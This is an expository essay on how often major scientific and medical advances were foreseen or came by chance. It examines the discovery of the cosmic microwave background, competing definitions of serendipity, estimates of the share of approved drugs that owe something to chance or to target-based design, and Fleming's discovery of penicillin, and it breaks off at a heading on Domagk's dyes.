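# How often major scientific and medical advances were foreseen, and how often they came as a surprise

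## What it means for a discovery to be foreseen

Scientific discoveries differ in how far anyone foresaw them. Some end a search that people had planned for years around a stated problem, while others start from an observation that nobody wanted and nobody could at first explain. The second kind is usually called serendipity, which means making a valuable discovery without looking for it, by noticing something unexpected and working out its value. The share of discoveries that came as a surprise matters for how governments fund research, because defenders of research without practical goals have long cited serendipity as evidence. It also matters for AI systems that do research. If most major advances needed an unanticipated solution, meaning one whose route nobody could have named when the aim was set, these systems would have to find such solutions too.

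Some discoveries are hard to classify as either foreseen or surprising. One is the cosmic microwave background, a faint thermal radiation, 2.7 K above absolute zero, that fills all of space and is left over from a hot early phase of the universe. The physicists Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted it in 1948. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories, found it in 1964–65 while trying to do something else, unaware of the prediction.

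### The prediction and the accident

Alpher and Herman came to the radiation by way of the chemical elements. With George Gamow, who had taught Alpher, they supposed that the elements built up early in the history of the universe as atomic nuclei captured neutrons. As Peebles (2013), in *Discovery of the hot Big Bang*, reconstructs the work, a young universe containing only matter gave absurd answers: neutrons would have had so much time to join up with protons that no hydrogen would be left. A sea of very hot radiation cured the problem. It made the universe expand faster, and it broke up the first compound nuclei until the temperature had dropped to about a billion degrees, which fixed the moment when building could begin. Since then the radiation has cooled with the cube root of the density of matter, so its present temperature T₀ follows from the temperature T₁ and density ρ₁ at that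 moment and the density ρ₀ today:

T₀ = T₁ × (ρ₀ / ρ₁)^(1/3)

Matter densities of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ grams per cubic centimetre in the early universe and 10⁻³⁰ today give a present temperature of just under 6 K. Alpher and Herman published a value of "about 5° K".

The closeness of that figure to 2.7 K is partly luck. Peebles shows that the early density printed in Alpher and Herman's 1948 paper would have given 19 K. They appear to have used a different density, which they had fitted to the abundances of all the elements. That fit mistakenly assumed that the heavy elements formed along with the light ones, but stars made most of the heavy ones. *Understanding Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* (2021) calls the prediction "just a happy coincidence". Over the next decade, Gamow and his collaborators gave temperatures from 3 to 50 K, according to *The Cosmic Microwave Background*, and the 1948 paper did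 not suggest that the equipment of the day could detect the radiation. Alpher and Herman had good grounds for predicting the radiation, but much weaker grounds for predicting its temperature.

Penzias and Wilson wanted to measure the weak radio glow of the halo around our own galaxy. They used a 20-foot horn antenna that Bell Laboratories had built to receive signals bounced off the Echo satellite. Wilson's Nobel lecture, *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation* (1978), explains that they chose it because it picked up almost nothing from the ground, so they could hope to account for every source of noise in it. Before measuring the halo at a wavelength of 21 centimetres, they ran a check at 7 centimetres, where the halo should have been too faint to register, and compared the antenna with a reference source cooled in liquid helium. The atmosphere, the ground and the antenna walls should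 have added up to 3.3 K of noise, but Penzias and Wilson measured about 7.5 K.

Penzias and Wilson spent nearly a year ruling out sources of the noise, including New York City, the Milky Way, the solar system and particles left by a high-altitude nuclear explosion in 1962. They removed a pair of pigeons from the horn, cleaned up after them and taped over the riveted joints, but this made little difference. Then Penzias mentioned the noise to Bernard Burke of MIT during a conversation about other matters. Burke had heard of calculations by Peebles, who was working with Robert Dicke at Princeton, on radiation surviving from a hot early universe. Dicke's group was already setting up an experiment to look for it. The two teams published side by side in 1965. Penzias and Wilson left cosmology out of their letter, partly because they thought their measurement might hold up even if the theory did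 not. *Historical Aspects of Post-1850 Cosmology* (2014) records that the Princeton group did not know of the 1948 prediction either.

### Aim, route, result and use

People might foresee any of four aspects of a discovery such as the microwave background. The aim is the problem researchers set out to solve. The route is the kind of method or solution they expected to work. The result is what the experiment, trial or observation showed, and the use is what the discovery turned out to be good for.

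Penzias and Wilson aimed to study the galactic halo, not to find the relic radiation. They had planned their method with great care, building their radiometer to make an absolute measurement of faint, even background noise. A deliberate search for the radiation would have needed much the same measurement. The result surprised them, but it would not have surprised Alpher and Herman, who had published their prediction sixteen years earlier, or Peebles, whose preprint put the temperature at 10 K or more. Nobody fully foresaw how the discovery would be used. Dicke was thinking of a universe that alternates between expansion and collapse, with a hot bounce each time that destroys the heavy elements from the previous cycle. Satellites have since measured the radiation in such detail that it supplies much of the evidence for the modern theory of an expanding universe with a hot beginning.

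Whether a discovery was foreseen also depends on whose foresight counts. Two members of Dicke's group, Peter Roll and David Wilkinson, finished their own measurement of the cosmic microwave background in December 1965 and got 3.0 K. If Burke had never passed on what he had heard, the group would probably have discovered the radiation at about that time, as planned. The accident determined who found it and in which year, but may have changed little else.

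The prediction also played no role in the discovery, according to Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues (2009) in *The exploration of the unknown*. They cite Wilkinson's remark that Dicke could have detected the radiation in 1946 with a simple system he had built to measure water vapour in the air. In 1961, E. A. Ohm of Bell Laboratories reported 3.3 K of unexplained noise in the horn antenna's satellite receiver, but the excess was smaller than his experimental error and few people paid attention. Two Soviet physicists looking for evidence of the radiation in 1964 read Ohm's paper but misunderstood it. Gamow's group might have pressed somebody to look for the radiation if it had included experimentalists. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) contrasts this weakness with Dicke's habit of working on theory and experiment together.

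### Walpole's word and Merton's datum

The English writer Horace Walpole coined "serendipity" in a letter to Horace Mann dated 28 January 1754, which The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016) reprints. He had found a link between two Italian families in an old book of coats of arms, and it reminded him of a "silly fairy tale" about three princes of Serendip who kept making discoveries "by accidents and sagacity, of things which they were not in quest of". One of them worked out that a mule blind in the right eye had recently travelled the same road, because the grass had been eaten only on the left, where it was worse. Walpole insisted that "no discovery of a thing you are looking for comes under this description". He called his own find only "almost" serendipity, presumably because he had opened the book hoping for something of the sort.

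The idea of serendipity is older than the word, and *The prehistory of serendipity, from Bacon to Walpole* (2015) traces it to a formula of Francis Bacon's. The word was rarely used in its first two centuries. The sociologist Robert K. Merton and his co-author Elinor Barber found only 135 mentions of it in print from that period, according to *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context* (Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues, 2014).

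Merton brought the term "serendipity" into social science in the 1940s and gave it a more exact meaning. In his "serendipity pattern" of 1948, a researcher comes across an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic" datum and uses it to build a new theory or extend an old one. Corneli and colleagues explain that a datum is unanticipated if it turns up during work on an unrelated hypothesis, anomalous if it conflicts with existing theory or established facts, and strategic if trying to resolve the conflict has implications for theory. Ohm's excess noise was unanticipated but not anomalous, because it was smaller than the measurement error. Penzias and Wilson's reading became anomalous once they trusted their helium reference, and strategic only when Burke told them about Princeton.

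Merton thought Walpole's condition too restrictive. In 1989, Royston Roberts wanted to keep it, and proposed the name "pseudoserendipity" for an accident that leads to something the researcher was already looking for. His example was Charles Goodyear, who had spent ten years trying to make rubber that could withstand temperature changes when a mixture of rubber and sulphur accidentally touched a hot stove and came out as he wanted. Goodyear had foreseen the aim and use of his discovery but was surprised by how he reached it. His discovery counts as serendipity under Merton's definition but not under Walpole's, so two careful historians could go through the same list of discoveries and report quite different shares of serendipity.

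### Four types and four mechanisms

Ohid Yaqub, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, collected 118 supposedly serendipitous discoveries from Merton's archive and later dropped eight. *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2017) sorts them by whether the researchers were searching with a defined problem in mind and by what the discovery then solved. This gives four types, which Yaqub named after Walpole, Merton, Vannevar Bush (who wrote the blueprint for postwar American science policy) and the economist Paula Stephan, who wrote of "finding answers to questions not yet posed".

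| Type | Targeted search? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | In 1897 Buchner, looking for a way to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation, found that yeast extract without whole cells still turned sugar into alcohol. The study of enzymes grew from this. |
| Mertonian | Yes | The problem in hand, by an unexpected route | Goodyear's rubber on the stove |
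| Bushian | No | A problem that already existed | In 1879 Fahlberg, at work on a broad research programme, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and traced it to saccharin. |
| Stephanian | No | A problem that came up later | In 1903 Benedictus dropped a flask that broke without flying apart, because a film of dried collodion lined it. He later learned of injuries from flying glass in car accidents, and made safety glass. |

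Under this scheme, Penzias and Wilson's discovery is Walpolian. Yaqub acknowledges that the boundaries between types are blurry. Fahlberg's search, for example, looks much more targeted once we know that a sugar importer had set up the programme he worked in. Goodyear's classification depends on the period considered, because he was testing nothing when the spill happened, and only the ten years before it show that he had a problem in mind. Yaqub also required only that each story be plausible. His types therefore help distinguish cases but don't show how common each kind is.

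The types do not explain how a surprise comes about. Yaqub offers four mechanisms for this, and he thinks each is necessary to some degree but none is likely to be enough alone. One is theory-led serendipity, in which an expectation makes an odd observation stand out. Penzias and Wilson could tell that 7.5 K was odd because they expected a sum of 3.3 K. Another is observer-led serendipity, which depends on a particular person's instruments or habits of attention. Many scientists had operated on the African frog whose skin contains an antimicrobial substance, but only Michael Zasloff noticed it.

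Error-borne serendipity comes from spills, contamination and loose control. The physicist Max Delbrück recommended a moderate amount of such looseness, which he called "limited sloppiness". Experimenters measuring how many bacteria survive ultraviolet light had always worked under the same lighting, so they missed that daylight changes the result. Kelner and Dulbecco discovered this because they left their plates near the window only some of the time. The last mechanism, network-emergent serendipity, depends on someone else to supply the meaning or the skill, as Burke and the Princeton group did. Yaqub adds that a closed, like-minded network may hinder serendipity.

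He cites the microwave background under three of the four: the observers had a suitable instrument and did not know of the prediction, they suspected a fault in their equipment, and they needed physicists to explain what they had found. Theorists had also predicted the Higgs boson, a particle, long before anyone found it, but he does not count its discovery as serendipity at all because physicists were deliberately looking for it.

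### Luck, skill and the people around the discoverer

Copeland (2019), in *On serendipity in science*, argues that serendipity needs both luck and skill, and that whether they lead to a discovery depends on the scientific community around the person who has them. She rejects the common accounts that credit either fortune or a gifted individual. She draws on a case that Bernard Barber and Renée Fox described in 1958. Two scientists, Kellner and Thomas, each noticed at almost the same time that the ears of their experimental rabbits had gone floppy. Both were lucky enough to see it and perceptive enough to find it curious. Thomas went on to work out what the enzyme papain does to ear cartilage, while Kellner's research took other directions. Barber and Fox listed obstacles to such discoveries, including a shortage of rabbits, a shortage of time, fixed ideas about cartilage and a stronger interest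 in something else.

Copeland also disputes Roberts's category. She defines serendipity by an "oblique" relation between the outcome and the intentions behind what people were doing at the time. Whatever Goodyear wanted from his ten years of work, he had no hypothesis about heat when the rubber touched the stove. Copeland is right about how he reached the discovery and Roberts is right about what he was aiming for, so they disagree mainly over which of these should determine what the discovery is called.

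Her other point, that people call an observation serendipitous only after it has led to something of value, is a bigger problem for counting. Writers still mention Kellner's rabbits because Thomas made a discovery from his, and Ohm's stray 3.3 K because Penzias and Wilson made one from theirs. Odd observations that nobody followed up are missing from the record, so a list of lucky discoveries cannot show what fraction of surprises lead to something valuable.

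## How many approved drugs owe something to chance

Drugs are easier to count than most discoveries because regulators keep lists of those they have approved. These lists provide the total needed to calculate what share of drugs involved chance, which collections of lucky stories lack. In a widely quoted estimate, *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery* (Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson, 2012), a University of Auckland study, traced 347 of 1,437 marketed drugs (24.1%) to a serendipitous event. Among cancer drugs, the figure was 31 of 88 (35.2%).

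Other researchers have sorted drugs by the method that produced them. Their estimates of the share that came from aiming at a chosen molecule in the body range from 9% to 70%. The remainder does not measure the share that came from luck, though readers sometimes take it that way.

### From 84 accidents to 347 drugs

Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues collected their stories from three books and a paper by Hugo Kubinyi on chance and rational design. The books were Walter Sneader's *Drug Discovery, a History*, Jie Jack Li's *Laughing Gas, Viagra, and Lipitor* and Morton Meyers's *Happy Accidents*. A story qualified if it included a chance event and someone who saw its potential value, which is close to Walpole's "accidents and sagacity". The team then looked up each drug in DrugBank, a public database, and meant to keep only approved small molecules in clinical use. Small molecules are compounds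 light enough for chemists to synthesize and often for patients to take by mouth, unlike biologics such as antibodies and other large proteins.

This gave 84 drugs, or 5.8% of the total. For 31, the accident happened in a laboratory. The other 53 came from the clinic, where a drug developed for one condition turned out to help with another. Dimenhydrinate, for example, started as an antihistamine and became a travel sickness remedy after a clinical trial participant noticed the effect.

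The jump to 24.1% comes from derivatives, drugs made by modifying the chemical structure of an earlier one. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues searched DrugBank for drugs that resembled one of the 84 in structure and treated the same condition. They searched for shared substructures and also used the Tanimoto score, a standard measure of how alike two molecules are. If one molecule has *a* structural features, the other has *b*, and they share *c*, the score is

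T = c / (a + b − c)

which runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical features. The search found 263 derivatives.

A chemist who modifies penicillin so that it survives stomach acid knows the aim and the starting point, so the work may involve no surprise, even though it would have been impossible without penicillin's accidental discovery. The 24.1% is therefore the share of drugs that depend on an earlier accident, and the 5.8% is the share that had an accident of their own. The derivatives included in the larger figure are also concentrated in a few families. Penicillin, the tranquilliser chlordiazepoxide and the antihistamine promethazine account for 61 of the 263 derivatives, while 26 of the 84 parent drugs have none.

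The 5.8% figure understates how often a new family of drugs began with an accident, because it compares parent drugs with a total that includes derivatives. Removing the 263 known derivatives leaves 1,174 drugs and raises the share to 7.2%. That is only a lower limit, because the 1,090 drugs with no recorded link to an accident must include many derivatives too, and Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues did not count the families among them. If those families were the same average size as the 84 that began with an accident, about four drugs each, there would be about 264 of them, and the share would again be 24.1%.

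### How firm the list is

Some of the paper's sources, such as *Happy Accidents*, are books about luck, which could inflate the count. The paper's tables list the sources for each of the 84 drugs. Sneader's general history supports 72 of them, so most of the list does not depend on books about luck. But 35 of the 84 rest on a single source, so requiring a second would cut the total to 49. Only nine, including penicillin, lithium and cisplatin, appear in all four sources. A drug's absence from the other books does not prove that no accident happened, since each author chose which drugs to write about.

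| What counts | Drugs | Share of 1,437 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs with an accident of their own | 84 | 5.8% |
| The same, with derivatives | 347 | 24.1% |
| With derivatives, leaving out four disputed drugs and their families | 328 | 22.8% |
| With derivatives, where at least two of the four sources list the parent drug | 260 | 18.1% |
| With derivatives, where all four sources list the parent drug | 74 | 5.1% |

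Some entries break the paper's rules. The list includes LSD, which was not an approved medicine in 2012, and terfenadine, an allergy drug that left the American market in the late 1990s. The paper counts chlorpromazine, which treats psychosis, as a derivative of promethazine, which treats allergies. It also counts progesterone, a hormone the body makes, as a derivative of norethindrone, a synthetic imitation of that hormone. Dicoumarol appears twice, once on its own and once under warfarin, and penicillin G appears as a derivative of penicillin. Correcting these two apparent double counts would change the total by about a tenth of a percentage point.

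Four of the parent drugs are more seriously in question, because others cite them as products of design or systematic search. Vincent, Nueda and colleagues (2022), in *Phenotypic Drug Discovery*, describe the leukaemia drug imatinib as the first rationally designed kinase inhibitor approved in the United States. Kinases are enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching a phosphate group to them. Sorafenib, another cancer drug, came from a search for compounds that block a particular kinase. Streptomycin came from a systematic search through soil microbes, and captopril, a blood pressure drug, is a standard example of design. Li's book is a source for all four entries and the only source for imatinib and sorafenib.

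Removing these four drugs, along with eight derivatives of captopril and seven of streptomycin, cuts the count by 19 to 328, or 22.8%. The cancer figure falls from 31 to 29 of 88, or 33.0%. The disputed cases therefore hardly affect the headline number, which depends far more on whether derivatives count and how much confirmation each story needs.

### Where captopril belongs

Both descriptions of captopril contain some truth. In the usual account, the drug began with the venom of a Brazilian pit viper. In the 1960s the pharmacologist Sérgio Ferreira found that the venom strengthened the action of bradykinin, a substance that widens blood vessels. It did this partly by blocking an enzyme that breaks down bradykinin and also makes a hormone that raises blood pressure. Chemists at the drug company Squibb isolated a peptide from the venom. The peptide lowered patients' blood pressure, but only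 when injected.

David Cushman and Miguel Ondetti of Squibb then wanted a small molecule that would do the same job and could be taken as a pill. They reasoned that the enzyme probably resembled a better-understood digestive enzyme that also has a zinc atom at its active site. Starting from a known inhibitor of the digestive enzyme, they designed compounds to fit the target enzyme and improved them step by step until they had captopril.

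By the time of this work, the aim, the use and the route were all clear. Nobody at Squibb had planned the earlier finding that made the project possible, which came from venom research done with no such pill in mind. Captopril is therefore a designed drug that depended on an unplanned finding, rather than a laboratory accident.

Anyone counting the drugs that owe something to chance has to choose how far back to trace each drug's origins. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues count lisinopril because it followed captopril, an earlier drug of the same kind. By the same reasoning, captopril could count because it followed the venom work. If the count can go back any number of steps, almost every drug will have a lucky find somewhere in its ancestry, and the percentage will be of little use for understanding how drug discovery works.

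### Accidents that nobody reported

Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues believe that their figure is too low. They used only four sources, and they note that researchers may leave a lucky event out of their reports and present the work as ordinary scientific method. They counted a drug as involving no accident if they found no account of one, so unreported accidents would make the true share higher than their figure. But some of the accounts they did find may be exaggerated, which would make the true share lower. Neither error can be measured from their data.

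They also write that all 53 clinical discoveries were pseudoserendipity in Royston Roberts's sense, like Goodyear's rubber. That is puzzling for most of these drugs, because a company that develops an antihistamine and ends up with a travel sickness remedy was not looking for that remedy. On that reading, the clinical discoveries best fit Walpole's strict sense of serendipity. These discoveries and their derivatives make up 200 drugs, or 13.9% of the total.

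The clinical discoveries are also unevenly spread, with 17 of the 53 drugs acting on the brain and nervous system by the paper's count. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues say this is because it is hard to design compounds that can pass from the blood into the brain, and because there are few laboratory tests for mental illness and pain. Without good laboratory tests, researchers have to learn a drug's effects from patients, and some of what they learn will be unexpected. The paper cites a dissenting view on psychiatry from Jeste and colleagues, who argued that few if any discoveries in that field were truly serendipitous.

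### Counting by method instead

Other studies examine how researchers searched for drugs, instead of relying on stories of luck. In target-based discovery, researchers choose a molecule, usually a protein, that they believe matters in a disease, then look for a drug that acts on it. In phenotypic screening, they test compounds for an effect on cells or animals, such as killing a parasite or preventing a seizure, without first choosing a molecular target. Target-based discovery became practical on a large scale in the mid-1980s, when gene cloning let laboratories produce human proteins for testing.

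Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, examined 259 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1999 and 2008. Of these, 75 were first-in-class, meaning that they worked in a way no previously approved drug did, and 50 of the 75 were small molecules. Phenotypic screening produced 28 of the 50 and target-based methods 17. Among the 164 follower drugs, which worked through mechanisms that earlier drugs had established, target-based methods produced 83 and phenotypic screening 30.

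A team making a first-in-class drug can rely only on theory to predict whether acting on its target will help patients, whereas a team making a follower drug knows it will because another drug has already shown it. Swinney and Lee (2020), in *Recent advances in phenotypic drug discovery*, restate the earlier study's conclusion that researchers often know too little about a disease mechanism when they start to design a new kind of medicine from it.

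Jörg Eder and two colleagues at the drug company Novartis repeated the exercise in 2014 with five more years of approvals and got a very different result. Of the 113 first-in-class drugs they found for 1999–2013, 78 were target-based. Another 25 started from a compound whose effects were already known, only eight came from phenotypic screening, and two fitted none of these categories.

Part of the difference comes from biologics, which Swinney and Anthony kept separate. Eder and colleagues counted 33 of them as target-based, because designing an antibody against a chosen protein follows the same logic as looking for a small molecule that acts on it. But even among small molecules alone, Eder's team counted more target-based drugs than others (45 to 32), while Swinney and Anthony counted fewer (17 to 28).

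The result also depends on which years are counted. Of the 113 drugs Eder and colleagues studied, 46 were approved in the last five years of their 15-year period, and most of those were target-based. Approvals reflect research from a generation earlier, since the median time from the first publication of an idea, target or type of compound to approval was 22 years. Of the 33 drugs found without a target, 29 began before 1985. This weakens the argument that phenotypic methods did better in 1999–2008 despite the industry's focus on targets, because work on many of those drugs began before that focus. However, Eder and colleagues found no statistically significant trend in favour of either approach across the 15 years.

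The third difference is in how the teams defined "phenotypic screening". Eder's team reserved the term for tests of large numbers of mostly randomly chosen compounds. Swinney and Anthony had used it for nearly any discovery made without a target, including drugs developed from a known plant extract or an old medicine. Swinney and Lee reply that the approach was always meant to be wider than random screening, and that its value lies in filling gaps in knowledge by experiment. Neither definition is wrong, but readers who see a count of 28 from one team and 8 from the other could easily think the teams disagree about what happened.

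### Sadri's 9.4%

The lowest figure for target-based discovery comes from *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023). Sadri reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years and concludes that target-based assays led to only 9.4% of all approved small-molecule drugs. The chemist and blogger Derek Lowe, quoted in *Types is Types* (2023), gives the numbers as 123 out of 1,144, or 10.8%, so the two versions must use slightly different totals or criteria.

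| Count | Drugs covered | Target-based | Found without a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinney and Anthony | 50 first-in-class small molecules, approved 1999–2008 | 17 | 28 |
| Eder and colleagues | 113 first-in-class drugs including biologics, approved 1999–2013 | 78 | 33 |
| Sadri | All approved small molecules | 9.4% | The rest |

The share is probably low because Sadri included drugs from long before anyone could clone a gene. Aspirin, for example, could not have been target-based. Sadri's 9% covers a much longer period than the 69% reported for 1999–2013, and most of that period came before 1999. Technology Networks' *Rethinking Target-Based Drug Discovery* nevertheless quotes the 69% and then presents the 9% as a sign of limitations that became visible later, as if the method had become much less successful.

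Age cannot be the whole explanation. Swinney and Anthony counted 17 first-in-class and 83 follower drugs from target-based work, or 100 in a single decade. According to Lowe, Sadri counted 123 in the whole history of medicine. Unless target-based discovery produced almost nothing before 1999 or after 2008, Sadri must have used a much stricter test of what counts. Lowe describes the 123 as drugs that came purely from target-based assays. He also reports Sadri's finding that such drugs have never outnumbered the others in any year's approvals, whereas in Eder's count they did so in most years from 2003 on. But Sadri counted all small molecules, while Eder counted only first-in-class drugs and included biologics.

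Few drugs go straight from tests on a single protein to a patient. Researchers first try the promising compounds on cells and animals and keep those that work best. Sadri argues that this selects for unintended helpful effects on molecules other than the official target. Vincent and colleagues note, for example, that imatinib's makers regarded it as an inhibitor of the abnormal protein that drives one form of leukaemia, but it also blocks other kinases, which probably helps it against several other cancers.

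Sadri goes further and blames target-based methods for the industry's falling productivity, but his count cannot establish that. Comparing the efficiency of two methods requires knowing how many projects used each and how many failed, and all three counts start from drugs that succeeded.

### Planned searches with unpredictable results

None of these studies was designed to measure surprise, but they are easy to read that way. A Project Syndicate commentary on the 28-against-17 result contrasts "rational" target-based discovery with a "random" phenotypic process. If all discovery without a target were random, Sadri's count would imply that chance produced nine out of ten small-molecule drugs.

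Paul Ehrlich's search for a syphilis drug shows that a drug found without a molecular target was not necessarily found by chance. *Phenotypic Screening in C. elegans as a Tool for the Discovery* describes how Ehrlich and his colleagues made 900 compounds and tested them systematically in infected rabbits. Compound 606 worked, and doctors began using it widely in 1910 under the name Salvarsan. Ehrlich had no molecular target in the modern sense, but he had chosen the disease, the kind of compound and the test. He could not have predicted which compound would work, but he did not need to, because he was testing hundreds of them.

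Many antibiotics came from the same kind of work. In what pharmacologists call the golden age, researchers tested substances on bacteria and recorded whether the bacteria grew, according to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*. They usually learned how a drug worked only later, sometimes many years after its approval. But they were looking for substances that killed bacteria, so finding one was not an accident, even when they didn't know the mechanism.

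Vincent and colleagues grouped a set of approved drugs by the kind of test that first connected each one with its disease. All the drugs that came from tests on cells were the result of planned work. The surprises came from patients, when an unexpected side effect revealed a new use, as with sildenafil and minoxidil. Their review also reports a lack of approved new uses found by deliberately screening collections of existing drugs.

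How much the planners knew varied a good deal. Risdiplam treats spinal muscular atrophy, a disease in which babies lack a working copy of the gene *SMN1*. Humans have a closely related gene, *SMN2*, but cells usually leave out a section when they process its RNA, so the resulting protein is unstable. Two research groups screened for compounds that would make cells keep that section. They knew the cause of the disease and the correction they wanted, and Swinney and Lee credit this knowledge with making a fairly simple screen possible. The groups did not know which compound would work or what it would bind to.

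The hepatitis C drug daclatasvir involved a bigger surprise. Researchers looked for compounds that stopped the virus from copying itself in cells, without specifying how. The compounds they found act on a viral protein called NS5A, which has no known enzyme activity. Swinney and Lee explain that researchers identified NS5A as the target by growing virus that resisted the drug and finding the mutations responsible. The planned screen had a conventional aim and method, but the solution was unanticipated, because a team choosing targets from a list would have had little reason to pick NS5A.

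Target-based projects also produce surprises. The cholesterol drug ezetimibe came from a project aimed at one enzyme, in which researchers noticed that their best compound lowered cholesterol in animals for some other reason. Swinney and Lee add that after choosing the right target, developers often still face the hardest part, which is finding a compound that acts on it in a useful way. The cancer drug imatinib works by holding its kinase in an inactive shape, and olaparib, another cancer drug, works by trapping an enzyme on damaged DNA. In both cases the developers needed tests in living systems to find such compounds.

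Someone who knew only that aspirin blocks a particular enzyme could not have predicted how long a dose would affect blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, use this enzyme to make a clotting signal, and aspirin disables it permanently. Most cells would make more of the enzyme, but platelets cannot because they have no nucleus, so a dose keeps working for the eight to ten days that a platelet lives.

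Drugs that started from known compounds are the hardest to classify as products of chance or design. Eder and colleagues remark that many of the 25 they identified go back to lucky findings made decades earlier. Nitisinone, for instance, came from a family of weedkillers. Toxicologists studying its side effects learned that it blocks a step in the breakdown of the amino acid tyrosine, and this turned out to help children with a rare inherited disease. But others, such as the quit-smoking drug varenicline, came from plant substances whose effects people had long known about. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues blur this distinction. They add that 10% of known drugs are natural products and 29% are derivatives of them, and conclude that chance rather than design largely determined which drugs exist. But extracting the active ingredient from a plant that people already use as medicine doesn't require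 the kind of luck they set out to count.

Sadri attributes 9.4% of small-molecule drugs to target-based assays, and Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues link 24.1% to a recorded accident, including derivatives. Their lists differ somewhat, but roughly two-thirds of drugs would belong to neither group even if the two groups didn't overlap. Most of these drugs probably came from people who deliberately tested or modified compounds for a particular use without knowing which would work.

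## Antibiotics: a contaminated plate and the screening of soil

Penicillin was discovered by accident, from a contaminated culture plate in 1928. But most antibiotics came from planned searches. The sulfonamides, which came into general use before penicillin, grew out of systematic tests of dyes, and streptomycin came from a search through soil microbes. *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013) reports that nearly all antibiotics now in use are compounds found between the 1940s and the 1960s, or derivatives of them. Researchers found most of those compounds by screening actinomycetes, a group of bacteria common in soil.

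### Fleming's plate

People knew long before 1928 that moulds could act against infection. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks, Chinese and Romans put mouldy bread on wounds, and in 1870 John Burdon-Sanderson reported that bacteria did not grow in culture fluid covered with mould, according to *The Cell Wall, Cell Membrane and Virulence Factors of Staphylococcus aureus*. Foster and Raoult, in *Early descriptions of antibiosis*, note many other early accounts.

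Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, had spent years looking for substances that kill bacteria. In 1921 he noticed that his own nasal mucus dissolved a bacterium on a plate. According to *Did Alexander Fleming Deserve the Nobel Prize?*, Fleming said the bacterium came from his nose, but his assistant Victor Allison thought it had drifted in from air or dust. The active substance was lysozyme, an enzyme also found in tears and many tissues. It proved too weak to treat infections, but according to Hektoen International, Fleming might have missed penicillin seven years later if he hadn't discovered lysozyme first.

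In the summer of 1928 Alexander Fleming was studying staphylococci for a textbook chapter. Before going on holiday he left several plates on the bench for about a month to see how room temperature affected the colonies. *Alexander Fleming* describes how a spore, probably from the mycology laboratory downstairs, landed on one of them. Fleming was about to throw the plate away when he took a second look and saw a clear zone around the mould.

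Such a plate is hard to produce by accident. Penicillin stops bacteria from building their cell walls as they grow and divide, so it does little to colonies that have finished growing. The mould therefore has to start growing first. But bacteriologists normally incubate a fresh plate at body temperature for a day or so, according to The New York Review of Books, and that would have let the staphylococci grow before the mould. Ronald Hare, who had worked in Fleming's department, later proposed that Fleming had not incubated the plate, and that a cool spell favoured the mould before warmer weather let the bacteria grow.

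Asimov Press' *The Penicillin Myth* describes other problems with the story. Fleming said he found the plate on 3 September, but his first notebook entry is dated 30 October. A rival theory holds that he was deliberately testing moulds for lysozyme. One reader reported in a comment on the article that an index of Fleming's papers lists many tests of moulds, but all are either undated or later than the discovery. That favours Hare's theory, although the same reader wondered whether the temperature inside a laboratory with closed windows would have followed the outdoor temperature closely enough.

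How much of the discovery counts as foreseen depends on which theory is right. If Hare is right, Fleming had a long-standing aim but found the answer while doing something else, much as Goodyear did with rubber. If Fleming was testing moulds for lysozyme, he had also chosen the method, and only the result surprised him. The surviving records seem too sparse to show which theory is correct.

Fleming then checked whether other moulds had the same effect. His 1929 paper, *On the antibacterial action of cultures of a penicillium*, lists five other kinds of mould and eight strains of *Penicillium*. Only one of these 13 moulds inhibited bacteria, a *Penicillium* strain that looked exactly like the contaminant. A spore from any of the other 12 would have left no clear zone. But anyone who had deliberately tested all 13 would have found penicillin. The matching strain may, however, have been available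 only because it came from the same laboratory as the original contaminant.

The paper's full title refers to using the cultures to isolate *B. influenzae*, a bacterium that penicillin does not stop. Adding penicillin to a plate suppressed other bacteria and let this one grow. Fleming also suggested using penicillin as an antiseptic, so he foresaw some medical use, but much less than it turned out to have.

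### The work at Oxford

Fleming could not purify the unstable substance. He sent the mould to anyone who asked, but nobody isolated a drug from it for a decade, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*. Lack of evidence that it worked in patients was only part of the problem. In 1930 Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, used penicillin to cure eye infections in newborn babies, but nothing came of the finding (Henry, 2019, in *Etymologia*).

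Howard Florey and Ernst Chain at Oxford came to penicillin through their study of the enzyme lysozyme, which led Chain to Fleming's paper. Chain later said that scientific interest had drawn him to penicillin, so even this stage did not begin as a search for a drug. Their colleague Norman Heatley found a way to extract penicillin by moving it from acidified broth into an organic solvent, and then into fresh, less acidic water, which left many impurities behind. Linda Hall Library's *Alexander Fleming* calls Heatley's contribution indispensable, though the 1945 Nobel Prize went to Fleming, Florey and Chain because at most three people can share it.

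In 1940 the Oxford team showed that penicillin dramatically improved the condition of mice with streptococcal infections. A policeman treated in 1941 died because there was too little of the drug to finish his course. *Microbial Resistance Movements* calls his treatment the first recorded use of penicillin in a human, but Paine had already treated patients with it. After the mouse experiments, the aim, route and use were clear, and the remaining work was to produce enough penicillin and purify it.

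The planned project at Oxford therefore could not have succeeded without Fleming's earlier finding on the contaminated plate. Without that plate, doctors would probably still have had streptomycin at about the same time, from Selman Waksman's search through soil microbes, and penicillin later. Waksman's search produced its first antibiotic in 1940, the same year as the Oxford mouse experiments.

### Domagk's dyes

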